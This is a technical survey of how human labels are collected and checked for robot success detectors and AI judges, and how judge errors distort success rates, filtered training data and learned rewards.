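A judge's accuracy varies so much between laboratories that nobody can rely on a published score, so even a judge that works without training needs human labels to check its accuracy. Most other detectors also need labels for training. The amount of labelling depends on what people have to mark and how many tasks the labels cover.

### Six kinds of label

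The quickest label to produce is an image marked as success or failure. With HIL-SERL, an operator collects about 1,200 of these images in five minutes, and they train a network to recognise the finished task in one set-up. But the images come from only about ten attempts, so many are nearly identical.

A verdict on a whole episode takes longer, because each one requires a new attempt, and it records whether the robot succeeded but not when. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) tested seven policies on 12 tasks with low-cost arms. One operator supervised three robot stations at once and spent about ten seconds of active work on each episode, including resetting the scene, or about seven hours for all 2,518 episodes. The team estimated the ten-second figure afterwards, and it excludes the time spent watching.

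Marking the first successful frame supplies that moment, and software can then label the other frames, as it did for RoboCat.

Labelling every frame with a reward value records progress as well as success, so a policy can get some guidance before it first succeeds. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues had people draw these values as a curve, so one person could label hundreds of frames a minute.

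A grade places the whole attempt on a scale, so a model can learn the difference between a near miss and an attempt that never got going. In a comparison, a person watches two attempts and picks the better one. The annotators in *RobotArena ∞* (2025) see two videos side by side, describe what each robot did, and then choose one or declare a tie. Comparisons are useful for failed attempts that are hard to grade, but they can't establish whether either attempt succeeded. The usual model for them, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each policy an ability θ:

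P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

A's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two policies' abilities. A wins 73% of the time whether the abilities are 2 and 1 or −1 and −2, so the same comparisons could come from two good policies or two bad ones.

### Reward sketching

Cabi and colleagues wanted to reuse all of their robot's recordings, over 400 hours of video, much of it from other tasks. To label an episode for a new task, an annotator drags through the video while drawing the robot's progress as a curve between 0 and 1. A green band at the top marks the values for frames in which the robot has achieved the goal. A full episode lasts 20 seconds and has 200 frames, so an annotator working at 300 frames a minute would take 40 seconds to sketch it.

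Annotators agreed on which of two moments was closer to the goal, but often not on the height of the curve. The reward model r therefore learns mainly from order. For two frames of one episode whose sketched values differ by more than 0.2, the loss is

ranking loss = max(0, r(lower frame) − r(higher frame) + 0.1)

The first loss falls to zero once the model scores the frame with the higher sketched value at least 0.1 above the other frame. If one annotator draws 0.3 and 0.6 for two frames and another draws 0.5 and 0.8 for the same frames, both sketches have the same effect. A second loss, with ten times the weight, pushes the model's score above 0.9 for frames sketched above 0.85 and below 0.7 for the rest.

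The trained model then scores every stored episode, and a policy learns from the scored episodes without running the robot. People sketched 894 episodes for lifting a green object, 1,201 for stacking it on a red one and 585 for lifting a cloth. In each case, this was between 1.6% and 3.2% of the episodes in the collection used for that task. At 40 seconds each, the stacking sketches would take about 13 hours.

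The team added some sketches after training the first policies, which often exploited the reward model. An annotator sketched some of the episodes where this happened, and the team retrained the reward model and the policy. This usually took two or three rounds. The number of labels therefore depends partly on how many of the reward model's errors the policy exploits.

The final policies lifted familiar objects in 80% of trials and stacked them in 60%. With unfamiliar objects, the rates were 50% and 40%. Each of these rates comes from only ten starting positions. Lifting the cloth succeeded in 74% of 50 trials. Policies trained only on episodes from their own task almost always failed, so scoring old recordings was essential. But every robot policy learned from sketched rewards, so the results don't show whether sketching reward curves produces better policies than simply marking success.

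In a separate experiment, a robot learned to insert a USB key while people corrected the reward model. They sketched rewards for 100 demonstrations beforehand and for about 65 more episodes during training. The robot's success rate, averaged over three runs, exceeded 80% within eight hours. Cabi and colleagues caution that sketching is hard for tasks where speed matters or the motion repeats, as in walking.

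### Learning from unlabelled episodes

*Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) uses unlabelled episodes as well as labelled ones to train the reward model. The four tasks, all for a simulated arm, were putting an object in a box, inserting an object, sliding an object and stacking a banana. Each task had about 8,000 recorded episodes, half of which were available for learning the reward. The labels came from the simulator's true reward, so they contain no human error.

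One method starts with 181 to 371 known successful episodes per task. It treats their frames as failures up to a chosen time and as successes after it, and treats every frame of the unlabelled episodes as a failure. To refine these guesses, it splits the data in half, trains a classifier on each half, and uses each classifier to relabel the half it wasn't trained on. After several rounds, the labels depend less on the chosen time.

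The team labelled only about one success in sixteen and treated all unlabelled episodes as failures, so for every known success, roughly fifteen others were treated as failures at the start of training. As with VICE, these mistakes lower the scores of successes, but real failures should still score lower than successes do.

A second method uses far fewer episodes, 16 to 47 per task, but needs a label for every frame in them, and it treats frames from unlabelled episodes as failures. Policies trained with either method scored close to those trained on the true reward, whereas imitating the labelled successes reached only a third to two thirds of that score. Konyushkova and colleagues conclude that frame labels are unnecessary with 200 to 300 known successes but help when there are only 20 to 50.

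Without the unlabelled episodes, the frame-labelled method sometimes did no better than imitation, and even eight times as many labels seldom made up for their absence.

The training counts exclude another 59 to 101 episodes per task that the team labelled to choose among models and settings. Insertion used 16 episodes for training and 101 for choosing the model. The results also depend on the algorithm that trains the policy. With another algorithm, D4PG, a learned reward of this kind produced almost no useful behaviour.

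### Labels per task

The table counts training labels, except where it says otherwise.

| Detector | Kind of label | Number | Tasks covered | New labels for a new task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICE with queries | success images, then yes-or-no answers | 80 images and 25–75 answers per task | one | yes |
| HIL-SERL | images | about 1,200 per task | one | yes |
| *PAKT* | images | about 4,500 per task | one | yes |
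| *AutoEval* | images | about 1,000 per scene | those in one scene | yes |
| MT-Opt | images | about 5,000 per task | 12 | yes |
| Cabi and colleagues | value for every frame | 585–1,201 episodes per task | one | yes |
| Konyushkova and colleagues | known successful episodes | 181–371 per task, plus 59–101 for choosing a model | one | yes |
| Konyushkova and colleagues | label for every frame | 16–47 episodes per task, plus 59–101 for choosing a model | one | yes |
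| Flamingo, gear tasks | mark for every successful frame | 101,789 episodes, each marked for all six tasks | 6 | yes |
| RoboReward | grades, mostly generated automatically | 45,072 examples | many | for checking |
| Robometer | outcomes, progress and comparisons | over a million trajectories | many | for checking |
| Chen's RoboJev | verdicts, 10,216 of them from other models | 52,598 episodes | many | for checking |
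| Zero-shot judge | none for training | 0 | any | for checking |

The numbers in this column aren't directly comparable. Labelling an image takes much less work than sketching rewards for an episode, and MT-Opt's total includes labels that follow logically from others. The Flamingo figure reflects how much data DeepMind had rather than how much the task required. The totals for the three general detectors include many labels that nobody assigned individually.

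Demonstrations are the main source of labels that need no human annotator. Datasets often label every demonstration a success because a person was steering the robot. Cabi and colleagues noticed that around 15% of their demonstrations hadn't accomplished the task by the end of the episode. Labelling every demonstration a success in a dataset with that failure rate would train a detector to accept failures.

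### Labels from other models

A laboratory can also let an existing judge, the teacher, label its episodes and then train a smaller detector, the student, on those labels. Cross-entropy is lowest when the student's predicted probability of success equals the share of similar episodes that the teacher labelled "success". If the teacher wrongly accepts a random 10% of pegs that stop on the rim, training moves the student's prediction for such pegs toward 0.1, so the student can learn to reject them all and become more reliable than the teacher. But if the teacher accepts every peg on the rim, training moves the prediction toward 1, and adding more videos labelled by the same teacher only reinforces the error.

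Requiring several teachers to agree doesn't remove the errors they share. Giving the student more images than the teachers saw doesn't necessarily help. Chen's main teachers judged four frames of each video, while RoboJev often trains on ten. If the robot drops an object between the teachers' frames, the student may receive images of the drop labelled "success".

The test set needs labels from people, because a student that copied its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, would score 100% against the teacher's labels.

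### How many labels a check needs

To estimate specificity, a laboratory runs the judge on episodes that people have labelled as failures and counts how many it rejects. If the true specificity is p and there are n independent failures, the 95% margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a true specificity of 90%, this gives:

| Labelled failures | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 8 points either way |
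| 200 | 4 points either way |
| 860 | 2 points either way |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. Sensitivity needs a separate set of successes. With 200 successes and 200 failures, and sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, balanced accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points. At ten seconds per episode, labelling those 400 episodes takes just over an hour of active work, and labelling 860 of each takes almost five hours.

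The robot may not produce enough of both successes and failures. *Rollout then Recycle* (Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen, 2026) released 3,118 labelled policy episodes from the ArmnetBench evaluation, and only 23% are clean successes. None of the 270 attempts at clipping a cable into its holder succeeded, so they can't be used to test whether a detector would recognise success at that task.

Small test sets are common. *AutoEval* checks its 95% accuracy requirement on about 100 held-out images. A detector that gets 96 of them right could have a true accuracy of only 90%. To reduce this risk, the team also steers the robot by hand and runs the detector on every image along the way.

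Images from the same episode don't count as independent tests. One version of the ArmnetBench data lists each episode three times, once per camera, and Selvaraj and colleagues warn users to keep all three together in either the training set or the test set. They also point out that a recording's length reveals its label, because they cut successes at the moment of completion but let failures run until the operator stopped them. A detector can learn to look for idle motion at the end, and testing it on the same collection won't expose the shortcut. Chen trained and tested RoboJev on ArmnetBench episodes, so this cue may explain part of RoboJev's gain over its starting model.

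A laboratory has to repeat the check after changing the camera, the task or the policy. The policy matters because it determines which kinds of failure the detector has to classify. Suppose a detector rejects 99% of obvious failures but only 60% of near misses. If one failure in ten is a near miss, its specificity is 95%. If half of the failures are near misses after the policy improves, the specificity falls to 80%, although the detector hasn't changed. Checking a new version of the judge takes less labelling, because the laboratory can run it on the recordings it has already labelled.

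### When people disagree

More labels don't help if people disagree about what the labels should be. *PROVE* (2026) evaluates mobile robots automatically, and a second annotator relabelled 1,000 of its test episodes. The two people agreed on 95.4%. If each had the same error rate e and their errors were independent, then

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

and e is about 2.4%. A perfect detector would then match the first annotator only 97.6% of the time. The PROVE detector matched the reference labels 96.8% of the time, so there is little room left to measure an improvement.

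A simulator's programmed success check isn't a safe replacement for human labels. The PROVE detector and the simulator's check disagreed on 8,677 episodes, and annotators who saw neither result agreed with the detector in 95% of them.

Agreement between labellers also depends on the length of the recording and the question they are answering. *RoboGaze* (2026) had two people annotate each of 914 clips in a benchmark for robot world models, which predict how a scene will unfold. Agreement on whether a clip contained a failure, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), fell from 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds to 0.63 for those over 80 seconds. If half the clips in each group contained failures, the annotators would have agreed on about 89% of the short clips and 82% of the long ones. In *PACER* (2026), which trains robots to take computers apart, two raters followed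 written rules. They agreed on all 100 cases they checked for success, but on only 93 of 100 for whether the robot had come near its target.

With grades, averaging several raters helps. The eight raters in *BOT-Scale* (2026) graded 800 videos from 1 to 5, and the correlation between single raters was 0.82. The standard formula for the reliability of k averaged raters is

reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

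With a correlation of r = 0.82 between individual raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.90 for the average of two raters, 0.93 for three and 0.97 for eight, so most of the improvement comes from adding the second and third raters.

Averaging can't settle what counts as success, however. In *RobotArena ∞*, one policy slowly lowered its arm onto the workbench and succeeded only because the target object happened to be in the way. Whether that counts depends on the criterion, which *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends stating in full. In its example, the evaluator didn't know which policy was running, and success meant that an energy bar was on a tray and the tray was on the table. Collisions with other items didn't count as failures. A detector can't learn a distinction that its raters didn't make consistently, as in the simulated household, where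 they reached only 88%.

### Where current robot systems get their labels

Large robot-learning systems still rely on people for success labels. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trains a policy on its own attempts at folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. People label each episode once, as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step before the last, then 0 for success or a large penalty for failure. In a successful episode, the sum of the remaining rewards is therefore minus the number of steps left. A second model learns to predict this sum from the camera images at any moment, so one label per episode provides a training signal for every frame. A fall in the prediction suggests that the robot has just made a mistake.

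For folding T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues collected 300 episodes in each of two rounds. For boxes they collected 960 per round, and a person could step in to correct the robot in 360 of those. If every box took ten minutes, the limit in the evaluation, one round would need 160 hours of robot time. Labelling the episodes at ten seconds each would add less than three hours. Training the robot to meet a stricter criterion, folding a shirt with its collar facing up, took another 600 episodes in each of two rounds, after which it succeeded 97% of the time. The team lists the reliance on human labelling as a limitation.

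People also provide most evaluation scores. In RoboArena, evaluators at seven universities scored 4,284 attempts. They also compared pairs of policies 612 times without knowing which policies they were watching, and explained each choice in writing. About 100 comparisons were enough to rank the seven policies well. Evaluators regularly gave two attempts the same score but still clearly preferred one for reasons that a success detector would miss, such as the robot moving faster.

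ArmnetBench's operators labelled each episode as successful, suboptimal or failure. They chose "suboptimal" for only 3.5% of episodes, so the labels are almost binary. *ArmnetBench v0.1* compares nine real-robot benchmarks, including itself, and only *AutoEval* and the older REPLAB score attempts with a learned detector. The ArmnetBench team plans to use a reward model to reduce manual scoring in a future version.

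## When the verdict becomes a reward, a data filter or an evaluation score

When a detector replaces human scoring, its errors affect everything that depends on the scores. The size of that effect can be calculated for the GPT-5 judge in *OSCAR* (Wu and Gao, 2026) because its error rates are known. The OSCAR world model generates video of what a robot's actions would lead to, and GPT-5 judges from the instruction and 32 frames whether the robot succeeded. It is prompted to accept only fully completed tasks. Wu and Gao tested the judge on 100 real clips from RoboArena, half of which people had labelled as successes. It agreed with the human label on 78 clips, correctly identifying 66% of the successes (sensitivity) and 90% of the failures (specificity).

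### What the judge does to a success rate

Suppose a policy's true success rate is s. The judge accepts some of the successes, as it should, and some of the failures by mistake:

observed rate = s × sensitivity + (1 − s) × (1 − specificity)

With this judge, a policy that really succeeds half the time gets 0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 38%. Other policies would score as follows:

| True success rate | 0% | 5% | 23% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
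|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 10% | 13% | 23% | 38% | 55% | 66% |

Wu and Gao conclude that the judge under-reports success. That holds for their balanced clips, but when a policy's true success rate is below about 23%, false positives outnumber missed successes and the judge over-reports success.

The scores are also compressed into the range from 10% to 66%, so a true difference of 20 points between two policies shrinks to about 11 points. Detecting the smaller difference takes roughly three times as many episodes.

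Solving the equation for s gives a correction:

s = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a score of 38%, the correction gives 0.28/0.56, which is the true 50%. The denominator is zero for a judge that guesses, so its scores can't be corrected. A small denominator magnifies every uncertainty. Here the sensitivity and specificity were each measured on only 50 clips, and that alone gives the corrected 50% a margin of error of about 14 points. If the score comes from 65 episodes, the margin grows to about 25 points, compared with 12 points if humans labeled the same episodes.

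The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new episodes as on the labelled ones. Wu and Gao measured the rates on real video and then used the judge on generated video. Its scores for seven policies differed from human scores of their real attempts by 1.73 percentage points on average. If the generated videos had matched the real outcomes, the measured error rates would produce such a small gap only for policies with true success rates between about 19% and 27%. Either the policies were in that range, or the generated videos showed too many successes, which partly offset those the judge missed.

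### When rankings survive and when they reverse

Researchers often only need to know which policy is better. If the judge has the same error rates for every policy and is better than guessing, the success rate it reports rises linearly with the true rate, so the policies stay in the right order. Apart from sampling noise, the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, would then be 1 even if every reported rate were far too low. A high correlation therefore supports the ranking but doesn't show that the success rates are accurate.

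The ranking can reverse if the error rates differ between policies. Suppose policy A succeeds 50% of the time and scores 38%, as above. Policy B succeeds 40% of the time, but its failures are near misses, and the judge accepts 30% of them instead of 10%. B scores 0.4 × 0.66 + 0.6 × 0.30, or 44%, and ranks above A.

In one simulated environment in *RobotArena ∞*, a vision-language judge scored the policy Octo significantly higher than all the others, even though Octo just lowered its arm slowly onto the workbench.

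### AutoEval's scores and human scores

*AutoEval* offers a direct comparison on real robots. Its success classifier is PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on roughly 1,000 labelled images per scene. An operator can collect these in under ten minutes by steering the robot. The classifier receives the last image of an episode and a fixed question, such as whether the drawer is open. In some scenes it can also output "invalid", for example when an object has moved out of reach, and the system then alerts a person. A second learned policy resets the scene between episodes. During one 24-hour run of about 850 episodes, people had to step in three times.

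*AutoEval* tested six policies on five tasks, with 50 episodes per policy and task, and compared its scores with human evaluations. The average Pearson correlation was 0.942. The paper also reports the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, MMRV takes the largest gap in human-measured success rate between that policy and any other that the two evaluations rank in a different order, then averages these gaps over all policies. *AutoEval* had an MMRV of 0.015, where zero means that both evaluations rank the policies in the same order.

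Both averages hide a weak spot. The published counts give a correlation of at least 0.99 on four of the tasks but only 0.72 on folding a cloth, which also accounts for most of the rank violation:

| Policy | Cloth folded, according to the classifier | Cloth folded, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 13 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Open π0 | 12 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| SuSIE | 9 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
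| MiniVLA | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Octo | 4 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| SuSIE-LL | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Open π0 ranks second when the classifier judges success and fourth when people do. The classifier may have accepted folds that were too small, and Open π0 may have made more of them than the other policies. But as Navasardyan and colleagues point out, the comparison tests the whole system, not just the classifier. Resets and ordinary variation between runs could also have contributed to the difference in ranking. The near-perfect correlations are partly due to the choice of policies, because only one of the six ever put the eggplant in the sink and almost any detector would have identified that policy.

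The team closely inspected 50 episodes and found three that the system had wrongly scored as successes, which they traced to failed resets. If the eggplant is still in the sink when an episode begins, a classifier that sees only the last image will score the episode as a success even if the policy never moved it. The rule Du and colleagues used for gears would catch this because it requires the first clip to show failure.

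### Scores from generated video

When the episodes themselves come from a world model, the judge's errors mix with errors in the video. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) tested the judge and the world model separately. The system, now called WorldGym, uses GPT-4o as the judge. On real recordings from the RT-1 robot dataset, GPT-4o recognised 81% of the successes. Navasardyan and colleagues give its balanced accuracy on these recordings as 89%, which implies a specificity of about 97%. GPT-4o therefore misses successes more often than it accepts failures, and would give a policy with a true success rate of 50% a score of 42%.

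Quevedo and colleagues then ran the policy OpenVLA in their world model and in LIBERO, a conventional simulator with a programmed success check. They also created weaker versions of the policy by adding noise to its actions.

| Policy and tasks | Success rate in LIBERO | Score in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 56% | 28% |
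| OpenVLA, long tasks | 47% | 16% |
| OpenVLA with slight noise, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| OpenVLA with more noise, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| OpenVLA with heavy noise, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

The judge's errors can't explain most of these gaps. A judge that recognised 81% of successes would still score the goal tasks at 45% or more, and one that accepted 3% of failures would score the slightly noisy policy at about 10%. The world model must have generated too few successes for familiar actions and too many for unfamiliar ones.

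Quevedo and colleagues say that their method preserves the ranking of policies, and it does among the three noisy versions. But averaged over the first four rows, the original policy has a true success rate of 67% and a score of only 42%, below the slightly noisy version's 50%. The 42% has a standard error of 15 points, so the two scores could be closer than they look or in the right order, but the method still failed to show that the original policy was far better. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that agreement with real rankings depends on which policies are tested, and that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states.

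Results with newer systems look better. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), GPT-5 judged generated videos of six policies in 90 sessions each, and its scores correlated at 0.983 with real success rates, with an MMRV of 0.002. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates policies for a surgical robot, separates the judge's error from the world model's more clearly. When people judged the generated videos, the estimated success rates were too high by 0.140 on average. With a trained video classifier as the judge, they were too high by 0.153, so nearly all of the bias came from the world model.

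The choice of judge matters more when the outcome is hard to see. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) reports that judges agreed well on simple tasks but varied more on tasks involving contact, stacking or soft objects. The team tried three models and kept the two that agreed best. Selecting judges this way makes the scores more stable but doesn't remove their shared errors.

### Adding a few human labels

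A more reliable approach is to have people label a random sample of the same episodes that the judge scores. The estimate is then

judge's rate on all episodes + (human rate − judge's rate on the sample)

If people rate the sample's success rate 12 percentage points higher than the judge does, the overall score rises by 12 points. This correction doesn't assume that error rates carry over from another laboratory or policy. Survey statisticians use a refined version that multiplies both of the judge's rates by a weight chosen to minimize the margin of error.

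The benefit of the extra verdicts depends on the judge's accuracy. Suppose the true success rate is 50%, the judge scores 1,000 episodes, and people label 100 of them. The human labels alone have a margin of error of 9.8 percentage points. With the GPT-5 judge's error rates, the simple correction reduces the margin to 9.0 points and the weighted version reduces it to 8.2. The 900 additional verdicts thus help only as much as about 43 more human labels would. A judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity would reduce the margin to 5.1 points, as much as about 270 more human labels would.

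Checking every verdict is often simpler than checking a sample. According to *AutoEval*, a person can review the report on 50 episodes in one or two minutes, correcting wrong verdicts and removing episodes with failed resets. At that speed, 1,000 episodes would take 20 to 40 minutes. This speed is possible when the first and last images show the outcome. Sampling makes more sense when a person has to watch the whole video.

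### Filtering training data

For a data filter, the important number is the share of kept episodes that truly succeeded:

share = s × sensitivity / [s × sensitivity + (1 − s) × (1 − specificity)]

This is how the GPT-5 judge would filter 1,000 episodes:

| True success rate | Successes kept | Failures kept | Share of kept episodes that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 330 | 50 | 87% |
| 30% | 198 | 70 | 74% |
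| 5% | 33 | 95 | 26% |

The filter works worst for a weak policy, which needs good examples most. At a true success rate of 5%, nearly three quarters of the episodes it keeps are failures. For 90% of them to be real successes at the same sensitivity, the judge would need a specificity of 99.6%. False negatives do less harm if the judge misses successes at random, because the robot can make up for them by collecting about 50% more episodes. But if the judge always rejects successes in which the gripper hides the object, the filtered data will contain none of them, however long the robot runs.

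*Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2024) describes SOAR, a system in which five robot arms practised without supervision. CogVLM, an open vision-language model, chose a feasible task from a list and used the final image to decide whether the attempt had succeeded. The system trained only on episodes that CogVLM judged successful. Across ten scenes, the average success rate rose from 28% to 57% after training on each scene's own data.

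That gain doesn't show that the filter was accurate, because SOAR's policy can learn from failures too. An image generator turns the instruction into a picture of the next subgoal, and the policy tries to reach what the picture shows. In training, the picture is instead a later frame from the same episode. If the robot tries to open a drawer and only touches the handle, the episode is still a correct example of how to touch the handle. If the filter labeled that episode a success, a policy trained directly on instructions would learn that "open the drawer" means touching the handle.

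Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds of policy on six tasks:

| Training data | Policy that follows pictures | Policy that follows instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 33% | 0% |
| Plus filtered episodes from the same scene | 58% | 32% |
| Plus filtered episodes from all ten scenes | 65% | 28% |

They attribute the lower success of the instruction-following policy partly to wrong verdicts. This is plausible, but the table gives it little support. With data from the same scene, that policy gained more, 32 points against 25. Its success rate fell by 4 points when the training data grew, but that could easily be chance if each task had ten trials, as the rounded success rates suggest. Training on filtered data with known error rates would test the explanation directly. The earlier comparison of gear policies trained on data filtered by Flamingo and by a ResNet came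 closest to such a test, but both detectors were at least 95% accurate.

### Rewarding a policy

Filtering applies the detector's verdicts to existing episodes. Using them as a reward also changes which episodes the robot produces next, so it matters a great deal whether the detector's errors are random.

Suppose a robot learning to insert a peg succeeds in 2% of its attempts, and the GPT-5 judge supplies the reward. Random false negatives raise the average number of attempts needed for the first rewarded success from 50 to about 76. Random false positives add a lot of noise, since the judge rewards 98 failures and only 13 successes in 1,000 attempts. But a success still earns 0.66 on average and a failure only 0.10, so inserting the peg is still the best way to earn reward, and the policy learns to do it with enough attempts, though more slowly.

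Now suppose that one failure in ten leaves the peg leaning on the rim, and that the judge accepts all of these failures and no others. Its specificity is still 90%. But leaning the peg on the rim now earns 1 every time, while inserting it earns 0.66 on average, so the policy that maximizes this reward never inserts the peg. As the policy learns to lean the peg, an example of classifier exploitation, the judge's specificity falls towards zero and the reported success rate rises towards 100%.

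The false positive doesn't even have to pay more than a real success. Say the robot leans the peg on the rim in 20% of attempts and inserts it in 2%, and the judge accepts half of the leaning pegs. The average reward is then 0.113. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the push towards a behaviour is its frequency multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average:

- leaning: 0.20 × (0.50 − 0.113) = 0.077
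- inserting: 0.02 × (0.66 − 0.113) = 0.011

The policy therefore shifts seven times as strongly towards leaning the peg as towards inserting it, because it leans the peg much more often. Inserting still gets more reward per attempt, so the policy may switch to it later, but only if it keeps exploring instead of settling on leaning.

Systematic false negatives usually do less harm. If the judge rejects a success whenever the gripper hides the peg, the policy can learn to move the gripper away.

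The earlier robot experiments with RoboReward and Robometer show that the choice of detector can change how well a policy learns, but they don't measure the two errors separately. Each comparison replaces one detector with another, so sensitivity, specificity and the kind of error all change at once. A cleaner experiment would flip a known share of human verdicts, at random in one run and only for a particular kind of failure in another.

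The final evaluation also shouldn't use the judge that supplied the reward, because it would count the failures it rewarded during training as successes. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains policies by reinforcement learning inside a world model and tests them both in generated video and on *AutoEval*'s real robot arms.

### Retrying, and storing a skill

A robot can also use the verdict to decide whether to try again. A false positive makes it move on with the task undone, while a false negative makes it repeat a finished task, which wastes time and may undo the result. If each attempt starts afresh and succeeds half the time, a robot that stops at the GPT-5 judge's first "success" will have completed the task 87% of the time, after 2.6 attempts on average, compared with 50% for a single attempt. If only 5% of attempts succeed, the robot will have completed the task just 26% of the time when it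 stops. These percentages are the same as for the data filter because stopping at the first accepted attempt filters out the rejected ones.

False positives last longer when a robot stores a skill as learned and builds later skills on it. An obvious safeguard is to require several passes. If a judge accepts 30% of failures, three independent checks reduce this to 0.3³, or 2.7%. But suppose two thirds of those false positives come from a blind spot, such as a gap under the peg that the camera can't see. Then 20% of failures pass every check, and the other 80% each have a 12.5% chance of passing any one check. After three checks, the false-positive rate is

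0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125³ = 0.202

or about 20%. A hundred checks would still leave it at 20%.

Extra checks also reject good skills. A judge with 66% sensitivity passes a real success three times in a row only 29% of the time, if its errors are independent. Suppose a robot has tried to learn 100 skills, of which 10 work, and stores only those that pass three checks. It would store about 3 that work. It would also store 2 or 3 that don't work if errors are fully independent, or about 18 with the blind spot.

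Repeated verdicts from the same model are far from independent. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Gemini hardly changed over the ten runs by Saurabh and colleagues. *World-Gymnast* takes a majority vote over five verdicts on each generated video to reduce the variance of the scores. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeats the WorldGym evaluation with Claude Opus 5.5 and calls the model three times per video, each time with the same three frames. Votes like these reduce the effect of inconsistent verdicts on close cases, but they can't show events that happened between the frames. Repeating the attempt doesn't help either if the policy fails in the same way each time and the camera hasn't moved.

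A better second check uses different evidence. The robot can use another camera, move its arm out of the way and take a new image, or pull gently on the peg to test whether it holds.
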